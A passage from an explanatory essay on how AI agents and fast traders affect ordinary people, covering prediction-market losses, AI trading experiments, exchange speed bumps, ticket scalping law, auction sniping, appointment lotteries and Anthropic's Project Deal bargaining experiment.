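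Casual traders do worse partly because they like long shots. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of the money they put into them. Takers, who accept offers already on the market, bought more of these contracts than makers, who post the offers. People who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit on average.

People also bet too often that something will happen. Bartlett and O'Hara studied Kalshi markets about a single named person or company, where inside knowledge is most likely. In one, on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, members of his stepson's fraternity traded on what they had heard about the family's plans. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, makers charge everyone more to cover their losses to informed traders. On Kalshi the spread was only slightly wider, because takers overpaid for "Yes" by enough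 to cover those losses. Makers won 63.4% of these contracts, making 16.34 cents on each win and losing 23.13 cents on each loss, for an average profit of about 1.9 cents per contract. A maker can profit from other people's optimism without being fast, though speed helps it avoid losses to informed traders.

Exchanges also charge takers fees. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged only takers, not makers. Polymarket introduced taker fees in January 2026 and, according to Armani, gives makers 20–25% of the revenue.

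If every bot left, the remaining traders could lose only fees as a group, since they would be trading only with each other. In that sense the $131 million is an absolute loss. But Ana might still lose her money to a more skilled human, and she might find fewer and worse offers without the bots that post them. None of these studies compares the same market with and without bots, a comparison the Canadian fee nearly allowed for shares, so they can't show how much of Ana's loss the bots caused.

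### Would an AI agent have helped?

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model saw the current prices and its holdings, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. Doing more research didn't lead to better results.

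On February 9 the same models also began trading real money on Polymarket. Over the next month, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the losses were smaller because Polymarket had better prices or because models could choose from all its markets, while on Kalshi they saw a fixed list. Trading less may also have helped, since the model with the best result on Polymarket made no trades and so lost nothing.

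AI forecasting has improved quickly, and models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are now well behind the best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

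A forecaster can match the best humans and still have no way to make money, because a trader has to beat the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that includes questions taken from prediction markets and supplies the market's price. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price. An agent that repeated the price would have outscored nearly all of them, but it would have had no reason to trade. None of the forecasters reliably beat the price, after allowing for the chance that one of so many would get lucky.

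A forecast that is more accurate than the market price may still not be profitable after the spread and fees. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. "Yes" cost 32 cents and "No" cost 72, so the midpoint for "Yes" was 30 cents. The fee for accepting an offer was 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars at price *P*, or about 1.5 cents here. Suppose the true chance was 33%, and Ben's agent knew it. With the fee, "Yes" would cost him 33.5 cents and be worth 33, while "No" would cost 73.4 cents and be worth 67. He could profit by accepting an offer only if the true chance was above 33.5% or below 26.6%. He could also post an offer to buy "Yes" at 31 cents, without a fee, but might have to wait for someone to accept it. The models in *Prediction Arena* could only accept offers, so they paid the spread every time.

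### Turning a forecast into a bet

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trading leaderboard on which every agent lost money, although several had forecast better than the market. Gu and colleagues show that an agent with good forecasts can lose money even if trading is free, because it also has to decide what to buy and how much.

For a single yes-or-no contract, let *q* be the price, *p* the agent's forecast and *t* the true probability. One rule is to buy 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or sell if that number is negative. The expected profit before costs is then

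2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = (*t* − *q*)² − (*t* − *p*)² + (*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms measure how much closer the forecast is to the truth than the price is, and the third is never negative. So an agent whose forecast is more accurate than the price makes money on average, before costs. An agent with a less accurate forecast can make money too. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and the agent believes it is 90%. The agent's forecast is off by 30 points and the market's by only 10, but the agent still profits on average because it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60.

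With more than two outcomes, a natural strategy can go wrong. In an example adapted from Gu and colleagues, the forecast is closer to the truth overall than the prices are:

| Candidate | Price | Agent's forecast | True chance | Trade under the rule | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cents | 61% | 5% | Buy 51 | −$2.55 |
| B | 89 cents | 39% | 10% | Sell 50 | +$39.50 |
| C | 1 cent | 0% | 85% | Sell 1 | −$0.84 |

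An agent that bets only where it disagrees most with the market buys candidate A for 10 cents when it is worth 5 cents. An agent that trades every candidate in proportion to its disagreement makes about $36 on average, nearly all of it from selling candidate B, which is overpriced.

Gu and colleagues spent a month testing rules of this kind with real money on Kalshi and reported encouraging returns. The trial was short, and Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm, which has an interest in showing that good forecasters can profit there. If the method works, its profits come from other traders, so Ben's agent would gain partly at Ana's expense.

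An agent could help Ana without beating the market. It could warn her how badly 5-cent contracts tend to do, post an offer for her instead of accepting one, and withdraw it when news arrives. *Prediction Arena* didn't test this kind of help, because it told the models to make as much money as they could.

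## Speed bumps, and whom the delay protects

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange puts on some or all incoming orders, usually so that traders can withdraw out-of-date offers before snipers accept them. Most last a few thousandths of a second or less, which is long enough for a market maker's computer to withdraw an offer but too short for Ana to react. She therefore usually benefits only if market makers pass on their savings as better prices.

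### One piece of news under six rules

Suppose Ana and a market maker are each offering to sell a share at $10.02 when news makes it worth $10.10. A sniper's order to buy reaches the exchange 100 microseconds after the news, and the market maker's message to withdraw its offer arrives 150 microseconds after the news. Ana needs a minute to withdraw hers. Some exchanges also accept pegged offers, whose prices the exchange adjusts to follow prices elsewhere. Suppose this exchange does, and that it receives the new prices 300 microseconds after the news.

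| Rule (delays in microseconds) | Sniper's order takes effect | Market maker's withdrawal takes effect | Whose offer escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 150 | Nobody's |
| 350 for everyone | 450 | 500 | Nobody's |
| 350 for everyone, but the exchange adjusts pegged offers at once | 450 | 500 | Any pegged offer, even Ana's |
| 4,000 for takers only | 4,100 | 150 | The market maker's |
| Random, 1,000 to 3,000, for takers only | 1,100 to 3,100 | 150 | The market maker's |
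| Random, 1,000 to 3,000, for everyone | 1,100 to 3,100 | 1,150 to 3,150 | The market maker's, 48% of the time |

An equal delay changes nothing by itself, because the sniper still arrives first. A random delay for everyone makes the race close to a coin toss, but the sniper can get around this by sending copies of its order. The fastest of ten copies beats a single withdrawal more than nine times in ten. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) mentions this problem. If Ana's offer has a fixed price, the sniper gets it under all six rules.

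The rule with pegged offers is roughly the one at IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, according to CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020). IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but adjusts hidden pegged orders without delay. A slow investor with a pegged order gets the same protection as a fast one because the exchange adjusts both orders. But the peg can only follow news that has already moved prices elsewhere. IEX is also small, with about 2% of the US market as of 2017, when 80% of its trading came from hidden orders, according to Chen and colleagues.

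### A random delay in Canada

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha reopened on September 21, 2015 with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on nearly all messages. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and posting offers of a minimum size, which was at least 500 shares. Someone offering 100 shares didn't qualify, so her requests to withdraw an offer were delayed too.

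Market makers used the extra time to watch other exchanges. Suppose a pension fund wants more shares than any one exchange has on offer, so it sends orders to several at once. Its orders go through elsewhere while the one on Alpha is still waiting. Market makers on Alpha see those trades, guess that the price is about to rise and cancel their offers to sell. Chen and colleagues found that orders large enough to use up the best price across the market bought or sold 85% of the shares displayed on Alpha at that price before the change, and 34% after it.

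Small orders did not have this problem. A market maker has little reason to avoid Ana's 100 shares, and trades that stayed on one exchange without using up the shares available at the best price grew from 18% of Alpha's trading to 46%. Speed mattered more than before among those who posted offers. Fast makers earned 1.61 cents a share more than slow ones on Alpha and 0.49 cents more on CX-2, a rival exchange with nearly the same fees. Slow makers did worse on Alpha than on CX-2.

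Studies disagree on whether this raised trading costs in the rest of the market. Chen and colleagues found that spreads across all the exchanges widened by 0.24 cents a share, which adds 24 cents to the cost of buying and then selling 100 shares. Market makers elsewhere received more of the large orders that Alpha's market makers avoided, and widened their spreads to compensate. But Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no material change in trading costs across the market, whether they compared Canadian shares with the same shares in the past or with similar American ones. They worked for Canada's central bank and the industry's self-regulator, and had confidential records that identified individual trading desks.

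Those records also showed that private investors' orders went through more often at the trading desks that used Alpha heavily. Institutions that used it heavily also got more of their orders filled, at slightly higher cost on some measures. This can be consistent with the drop to 34%, because these institutions had cut back on sending orders to several exchanges at once. Neither study suggests that the delay much harmed people buying a few shares. Alpha had also started paying takers instead of charging them, which gave brokers another reason to send it private investors' orders.

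In July 2023, Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of 1 millisecond. A fund's broker can now send its order to Alpha a millisecond before its orders to other exchanges, so that they all take effect together. TSX (2023), which has the same owner as Alpha, reports that the share of institutions' attempted volume that actually traded rose from 75% to 87%. For private investors, it rose from 86% to 91%, so the random delay had been preventing some of their trades too.

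### Helping slower professionals

The German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying takers in June 2019. The delay was 3 milliseconds for options on French shares and 1 millisecond for options on German ones, according to Voyles (2019). Market makers in options are unusually exposed to snipers because one firm may post prices for thousands of contracts, and a single piece of news can make many of those prices wrong at once.

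Eurex introduced the delay to help market makers "with slightly slower technology", who had been holding back their best prices for fear of the fastest firms. In Eurex's *Strengthening liquidity* (2020), board member Randolf Roth said that, after six months, more firms were contributing to the best prices and more volume was on offer, though he gave no figures. Investors had not yet moved more of their trading to the order book. Eurex has since extended the delay to other products, most recently to EURO STOXX 50 index options in October 2022.

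Optiver's *The verdict is in for Eurex's passive liquidity protection* adds, citing the exchange, that spreads on German DAX index options narrowed. Optiver is a market maker and gains from the protection, but it warns about long delays. If a taker's order has to wait and the maker's doesn't, the maker can watch the price before deciding whether to trade.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been harder to persuade. On February 21, 2020, it refused to let Cboe delay takers by up to 4 milliseconds on EDGA, one of Cboe's stock exchanges. A supporter of the plan had argued that the delay would cancel out the head start that microwave links give some firms on futures prices from Chicago.

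The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) lets an exchange treat makers and takers differently only if it shows that the difference is fair. Cboe had not shown how much sniping occurred on EDGA or explained why the delay should cover every stock, including those with no related futures contract in Chicago. The SEC's investor advocate objected that market makers would get the protection without having to offer better prices in return. Cboe answered that only a trial could settle whether investors would benefit.

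Crypto exchanges have since adopted similar delays. In 2026, Kraken began briefly holding takers' orders on perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price and never expire. Kraken's *Maker Protection* says that the ten busiest markets are exempt so that takers there aren't slowed, and that every perpetual listed after September 24 has the delay from the start. Its documentation gives a delay of 20 milliseconds as an example.

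### Three seconds at Crypto.com

Crypto.com makes customers of its prediction market wait three seconds when they bet on a sports game, but exempts market makers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). The wait is 750 times as long as the delay the SEC refused. In three seconds a market maker can learn of a goal and change its prices.

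Suppose Ana orders a contract on the home team for 50 cents. If the home team scores while her order is waiting, the contract's value rises to 70 cents, and the market maker withdraws its offer, so she gets nothing. If the visitors score, the value falls to 30 cents, and the market maker can keep its offer in place and sell her the contract for 50. If a goal is scored in one of every 500 three-second intervals, and both teams are equally likely to score, the delay costs her an average of 0.02 cents per contract.

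Sniping could easily cost her more. If one taker in a hundred is in the stadium and buys as soon as the ball goes in, the rule *h* = *pJ* means the market maker has to add 0.2 cents to the price to cover its losses. So even this lopsided delay could save Ana money, but only if market makers compete enough to pass the saving on.

Crypto.com's exemption is harder to defend because it goes to a class of trader. Eurex's delay depends on what an order does, regardless of who sends it, according to its white paper. If Ana posts an offer on Eurex, a professional who wants to accept it has to wait like everyone else. If Crypto.com's exemption also covers market makers when they accept other people's offers, they can snipe Ana immediately, while she has to wait three seconds to trade with them.

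### Polymarket changes its mind

Polymarket used to hold takers' orders for 500 milliseconds. Early in 2026, traders noticed that the delay on crypto contracts had disappeared without any announcement, according to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's website. Polymarket's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't list the removal, though it does date the fees that takers began to pay around the same time. By June, Polymarket had a new delay of 250 milliseconds.

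| Date in 2026 | Change on Polymarket |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Takers start paying fees on 15-minute crypto contracts |
| February 12 | Five-minute crypto contracts open, with the same fees |
| March 6 | Fees extend to all new crypto contracts |
| June 5 | Takers can no longer cancel an order during the 250-millisecond delay |
| August 17 | The delay on crypto contracts falls to 50 milliseconds |
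| September 4 | The delay rises to 150 milliseconds |

The June date comes from *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026), which says that bots had been sending and cancelling orders to get information about the market. Cancelling also protected snipers from mistakes. A bot could order at the first sign of a price change, watch for a quarter of a second and cancel if the price turned back. Now it has to go through with the trade if the offer is still there. Makers can still withdraw their offers during the delay, as Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle* confirms, so only they can now wait to see where the price goes.

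The 50-millisecond delay lasted only 18 days, which suggests it was too short to satisfy market makers, although Polymarket didn't give a reason. All these delays are too short for a person to use. Ana wouldn't notice an extra 150 milliseconds when buying a contract, and if she had posted an offer by hand, she couldn't withdraw it in that time.

### Charging the sniper

Polymarket's fees were also meant to stop sniping. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, reports that bots sniping crypto contracts traded mostly when the odds were close to even. The fee is highest at even odds, at 1.56% according to Polymarket and about 3.15% according to Chepkova, who writes that this peak fee is more than the bots typically made on a trade.

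Ana would pay a taker fee just as snipers would. In the sniping model, with ten investors for every piece of news and price jumps of 5 pence, investors pay a spread cost of 0.45 pence per share. If the exchange charges takers a fee and gives all of it to makers, competition lowers the spread cost by the amount of the fee, so a fee of up to 0.45 pence changes neither investors' total costs nor snipers' profits. A higher fee costs investors more than sniping did, and it doesn't end sniping until it reaches 5 pence, the full size of the jump.

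A smaller fee is enough to deter sniping when price jumps are small, which may be why a fee seemed attractive for contracts where bots made a little money thousands of times. But the fee has to be at least as large as the bots' gain, and ordinary takers pay it on every trade. A delay is better targeted, because 150 milliseconds can ruin a sniper's trade and makes almost no difference to anyone else's.

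Polymarket later made the fee a weaker deterrent. Since November 20, according to Polymarket, takers in its highest tier get 60% of their fees back, while beginners get nothing. A bot that trades enough to reach that tier pays less than half the fee Ana pays for the same trade. Makers receive at most 15% of the fees their offers generate.

Another of Polymarket's changes reduces the reward for speed without charging anyone. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall used to depend on a single price at the end. In August, Polymarket switched to an average price, which now covers 60 seconds for five-minute contracts. A jump in the last second could decide the bet under the old rule, but it barely moves the average.

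### A delay that a person could use

In shopping, people without agents are often the ones posting offers, so a long enough delay could protect them directly. Ana, for example, checks the listing for her used camera once a day. Each time the camera's value jumps by $60, agents watching the site cost her nearly that much. A delay of a few seconds would help only sellers whose own agents can change the price. If the site held every sale for four hours and let the seller withdraw, Ana would catch the outdated price one time in six and save about $10 on average. If it held sales for a day, she would always catch it. With an alert to her phone, an hour might be enough.

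The same rule would hurt Ana when she is the buyer. Suppose she books a hotel room for $80, and the hotel has an hour to confirm. In that hour, the hotel's agent can cancel and charge someone else $200 if a band announces a concert nearby, or keep her booking if demand falls. To help people without agents, the delay would have to apply to private sellers but not to businesses that can reprice automatically. Even then, honest buyers would have to wait, and some sellers would use the time to look for a better offer.

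A site could avoid the wait by copying IEX. It could let Ana peg her price to recent sales of the same model, or it could pause her listing when those prices jump, so she wouldn't need to react. This should work well for common products in standard condition, but less well for a spare room, because the concert may be the first sign that the price is wrong.

If Ana and Ben want the same apartment and only Ben has an agent, delaying every application by an hour still leaves Ben ahead. Delaying only agents' applications would help Ana if the delay were longer than she takes to find the listing and apply. The landlord's site would have to recognize agents, even those working in a browser where their owners are already logged in. It would also have to stop Ben from using his agent to find the apartment and then applying himself.

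## Tickets, online auctions and appointments where the fastest wins

Concert organizers often charge less for tickets than some fans would pay, and many public offices offer free appointments. When there aren't enough for everyone, the usual rule is first come, first served. Ordinary people do their own booking, and a few seconds can decide who gets a place.

Suppose a passport office releases 100 appointments at 9 a.m., and 1,000 people each try to book one, some of them using AI agents. Suppose also that people with agents always book faster than people without them, and that everyone within each group has the same chance.

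| Applicants with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 40 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | – |

Suppose 1,000 people want 100 appointments and 200 of them have agents. If the fastest requests win, half of the people with agents get an appointment and the 800 people without agents get nothing. A ballot, in which the office collects requests for a day and then draws lots, would give everyone a 10% chance. On average, 20 appointments would go to people with agents and 80 to people without.

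Ana has no chance once there are as many agents as appointments, even if nine applicants in ten are still booking by hand. Without the agents she would have had a 10% chance, so she is worse off in absolute terms. Ben's agent can make Ana's kettle cheaper by comparing prices, but any appointment it books is one that somebody else can't have. Better agents don't create more appointments. If all 1,000 people had an agent, each would again have a 10% chance, and some would be paying for a subscription. The main exception is that an agent can book a cancelled appointment that nobody would otherwise have noticed in time.

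### One buyer, 1,300 accounts

In the largest recent case, the US government sued REPS, a San Diego ticket broker, in October. The government alleges that REPS has bought more than 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,500 events since 2022, according to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026). For one Beyoncé concert, REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made about $109 in profit on each.

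That is about six tickets per account, and Ticketmaster's limit was between four and eight per customer. In a similar case, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleges that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert, when the limit was six. It also alleges that another broker, Elite Events, used 75 accounts to buy 277 Metallica tickets, also with a limit of six. On average, each account stayed within the limit, so the brokers' main advantage was posing as many different people. They also relied heavily on human labor. Elite Events had hundreds of people buying tickets, many of them abroad, and REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines.

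*How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) estimates that brokers and excessive platform fees together add over $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the US.

Ticket sellers don't always want to stop brokers who buy in bulk. Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics* describes the FTC's allegation that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster allegedly rejected an outside identity check in 2021 because it was "too effective" and could reduce revenue. Ticketmaster can charge fees on a ticket's first sale and again when a broker resells it.

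### Whether the law covers Ben's agent

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. The government rarely used it at first. The Department of Justice announced the first cases in 2021, including a $16 million penalty against one broker. When the FTC sued Key Investment Group in August 2025, the National Consumers League said it was only the second time the agency had enforced the Act.

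Enforcement has since become more frequent. The FTC made the Act a priority in March, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026). Elite Events settled in July for $10.7 million but will pay only $300,000 because it can't afford the rest. In September, a judge let the case against Ticketmaster go ahead, according to Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

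None of these cases involves an agent buying for its own user. VCPOST's *FTC Sues Ticket Broker for Using Fake Accounts to Grab Taylor Swift* (2025) reports that Key Investment Group has argued that the Act targets software bots and doesn't apply to its human buyers. But the Act's wording prohibits getting around a control, whether a person or a program does it. On that reading, an agent that waits its turn and buys two tickets through Ben's own account probably doesn't break the Act. An agent might break it by defeating a test meant to keep out automated buyers, even to buy a single ticket, or by opening several sessions to get several places in the queue.

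The Ticketmaster case could matter for personal agents too. The FTC argues that a ticket seller can break the law by failing to stop brokers. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, calls this a "perversion" of the Bots Act (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). If the FTC wins, ticket sellers will have more reason to block every automated buyer, including Ben's agent.

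The BOTS Act covers only event tickets. New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, bars outside services from listing or selling reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. It is aimed at websites that sell reservations. An agent that books a free table in Ben's name doesn't resell anything, though a company that charged extra for hard-to-get tables would be closer to what the law forbids.

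Both laws mainly restrain people who take far more than their share. They would do little for Ana if a thousand fans each sent an agent to buy two tickets. Those tickets would go to people who wanted to see the concert, but Ana would be no more likely to get one at the original price.

### Bidding in the last seconds

A seller can avoid a race for underpriced goods by taking bids instead, but an online auction can also end in a race. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum, and the site bids for them, only as high as necessary. The auction ends at a fixed time, and many people bid in the last few seconds. Bidders call this sniping too, although it doesn't involve an out-of-date offer.

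Suppose Ana would pay up to $100 for a lamp. She enters $50 and plans to raise her bid if somebody outbids her. Ben would pay $80. If he enters $80 a day before the auction ends, Ana has time to respond, and she wins the lamp for about $81. If he waits until the last five seconds, he gets it for about $51.

Ana can prevent this without an agent by entering $100 at the start. Ben's late bid then fails, and she pays about $81. The site's automatic bidding works as a simple agent that everyone has, but it helps only people who enter the most they would pay.

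Amazon used to run auctions with nearly the same rules as eBay's, except that any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes passed without a bid. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels (2002) compared 240 auctions on each site from late 1999 and early 2000, half for computers and half for antiques. Bids arrived in the last minute of 89 eBay auctions but only one Amazon auction, where the last minute is measured back from when the auction would have ended without that bid.

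More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were responding to each site's rules. Late bidding on eBay was also more common for antiques than for computers. An expert who bids early on an antique shows other bidders that it is valuable, and about a tenth of the late bidders who answered a survey said they waited to avoid this. Entering a maximum early helps Ana less with antiques, because she may not know what they are worth.

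The two sites also attracted different buyers and sellers, so Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, tested the rules in a laboratory. They randomly assigned people to two-bidder auctions with different rules and told each bidder what the item was worth to them, between $6 and $10. At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under all the rules. By the eighteenth auction, that share had fallen to about 10% in auctions where a late bid extended the time. In auctions with a fixed end, it had risen to 50% when one late bid in five failed to arrive, and to 80% when every late bid arrived.

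In the eBay survey, over 90% of late bidders had never used sniping software. They typically estimated a 10% risk that something would keep them from bidding at the end, and another 10% risk that their bid would arrive too late. An agent doesn't get called away, so it removes most of the first risk and probably some of the second. If the laboratory results carry over, more reliable late bids would lead to more sniping in auctions with a fixed end time.

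Extending the auction removes the advantage of bidding fastest and gives Ana ten minutes to respond, enough time if she is watching. In the experiment, auctions with this rule also raised slightly more money and more often sold the item to the bidder who valued it most. Ariely and colleagues caution against applying those two results to real auctions, because more bidders or more reliable late bids would reduce the losses from sniping.

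### Drawing lots for appointments

Governments usually want visa interviews to be equally available to rich and poor, so auctions are a bad way to allocate them. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) began after Germany's Foreign Office asked for help with scalpers, who were booking free appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai and reselling them for up to $500. In China, scalpers sold hospital appointments for up to 50 times the official price.

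Checking names doesn't stop scalpers. A scalper's software books every appointment under invented names. When a customer pays, it cancels one and immediately rebooks it in the customer's name. Appointments the scalper can't sell go unused, and the consulates had many no-shows. The consulates tried waiting before releasing cancelled appointments, but the software still booked them first.

Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting appointment requests for a period, such as a day, and then assigning the slots by lottery. Cancelled appointments go into the next day's lottery, so a scalper can't cancel a booking and rebook it for a customer. A request sent through a scalper has the same chance as one Ana sends herself, so she has no reason to pay the scalper.

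Unlike a scalper, Ben's agent books in his real name from the start, so it never needs to transfer anything. In a first-come system, a complete ban on transfers would stop scalpers who book first and find customers later, but Ben's agent would still beat Ana. To help her, the system has to stop rewarding speed.

The laboratory test involved 240 people in groups of six, with one scalper and five applicants in each. There were four appointments per round, worth between 50 and 100 points to each applicant. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market, then set a price and submit as many requests as he liked. In some rounds only three of the applicants took part, so there were enough appointments for everyone. Each group played 20 rounds under both systems. These are the averages once people had experience of all the conditions:

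| System | Applicants | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' profit | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 | 55 |
| Ballot | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Ballot | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

Profits are in points and include scalpers who stayed out and earned nothing. The applicants' gains take into account that only four of the five applicants could get an appointment when all five took part. In that case, the ballot nearly doubled their gain. Scalpers entered the five-applicant ballot rounds 137 times and made a profit only twice.

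All the groups used the first-come system before the ballot, so some scalpers may have left simply because they had learned that scalping was hard. But most of them came back when the first-come system returned halfway through.

### How people could beat a ballot

The easiest way to cheat in a ballot is to enter more than once. In the passport example, if Ben's agent enters him under five names and he can use whichever one wins, his chance rises from 10% to about 41%. If a scalper enters 9,000 invented people, everyone else's chance falls to 1%. About 90 of the 100 appointments then go to those invented people, even if the scalper can't sell them.

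Checking identity at the appointment makes the extra entries worthless to Ben, and checking it when people apply would also keep false entries out. According to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), a summary of the published study, the system probably won't work where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome, as at major concerts and sports events. Organizers could still ask for a deposit with each entry. At $20 each, 9,000 false entries would require $180,000 up front. Hakimov and colleagues find that a small deposit, refunded to those who show up, makes scalping even less attractive in a ballot. In a first-come system with high demand, scalpers could raise their prices to cover it.

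A ballot also attracts people who don't much want what they might win, because entering takes little effort and an agent can do it after a single request. If 3,000 casual applicants join the original 1,000, the chance of an appointment falls from 10% to 2.5% for everyone, including those who urgently need to travel. A refundable deposit would discourage some casual applicants, though it would be hardest on people with little money to spare. The office could also give extra entries to people who have waited longest or have urgent needs, as Hakimov and colleagues suggest, but it would have to check claims of urgency.

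Scalpers tend to direct appointments to the people who value them most, since those people will pay. In the five-applicant rounds where all four appointments were filled, the results differed little from the ballot's. In real life, willingness to pay also depends on income, so it is a poor guide to who needs a visa.

An agent's persistence is still an advantage in ballots. If Ben's agent enters ten separate ballots with a 10% chance in each, he has a 65% chance of winning at least once. Ana hears about only one of them and enters it, so her chance is 10%.

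An authority that controls the whole supply can reduce the advantage of speed by having people register once and wait their turn. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) describes a system in which the authority ranks registered people by its own priorities, breaking ties by lot. It then invites them to book in small groups. Anyone who misses out stays on the list, so they needn't keep checking for new appointments. British Columbia and Singapore used closely related systems for Covid vaccinations. If Ben were invited in a group of ten, his agent could still get him the most convenient time, but it couldn't take an appointment from anyone whose turn came earlier.

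## Bargaining between strong agents, weak agents and people

Delays and ballots can remove the advantage of being first, but they can't stop a better negotiator from getting a better price. Suppose Ana would sell her bicycle for as little as $30 and Ben would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so bargaining skill largely decides who gets most of the $50 difference. If Ben would have negotiated a price of $55 on his own but his agent gets the bicycle for $45, Ana is $10 worse off than she would have been without the agent.

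Most experiments on bargaining agents give everyone an agent and vary how good it is. They show how much a better agent helps, but not how Ana would do without one.

### An office market run by agents

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with their owners.

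Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterwards to exchange the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had answered a survey.

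| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability of a gap this large by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Owner's satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The median price was $12, so each price gap was about a fifth of the typical price. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

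The two price gaps nearly cancel out, so on these estimates two Haiku agents would agree on a price only about 23 cents lower than two Opus agents would. People with Haiku therefore got worse prices mainly when the other side had Opus.

People didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, even though Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets. Some of the 11 may have had good reason, since a person who badly wanted a snowboard might rather overpay for it than get a bargain on something else.

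The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company, spending money it had given them, so they may have had little desire to exploit each other. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to make, so the price gaps may overstate Opus's advantage if it found better opportunities. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has a financial interest in this result. Everyone in the experiment had an agent, so it didn't test how someone like Ana would do without one. She might haggle better or worse than Haiku, but she probably wouldn't have worked through more than 500 listings.

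### Older models and larger sums

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents had the list price, but only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. Compared with strong agents dealing with each other, weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid about 2% more.

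Those percentages come from the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive real estate must have dominated the percentages. All the models tested are now well behind the best, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022.

Even a weak agent did better than a buyer who doesn't haggle. Against the strong seller, GPT-3.5 got an average of 3.0% off the list price and DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1%. On a $30,000 car, those discounts would save about $900 and $1,800, respectively, while Ana would save nothing if she paid the list price.

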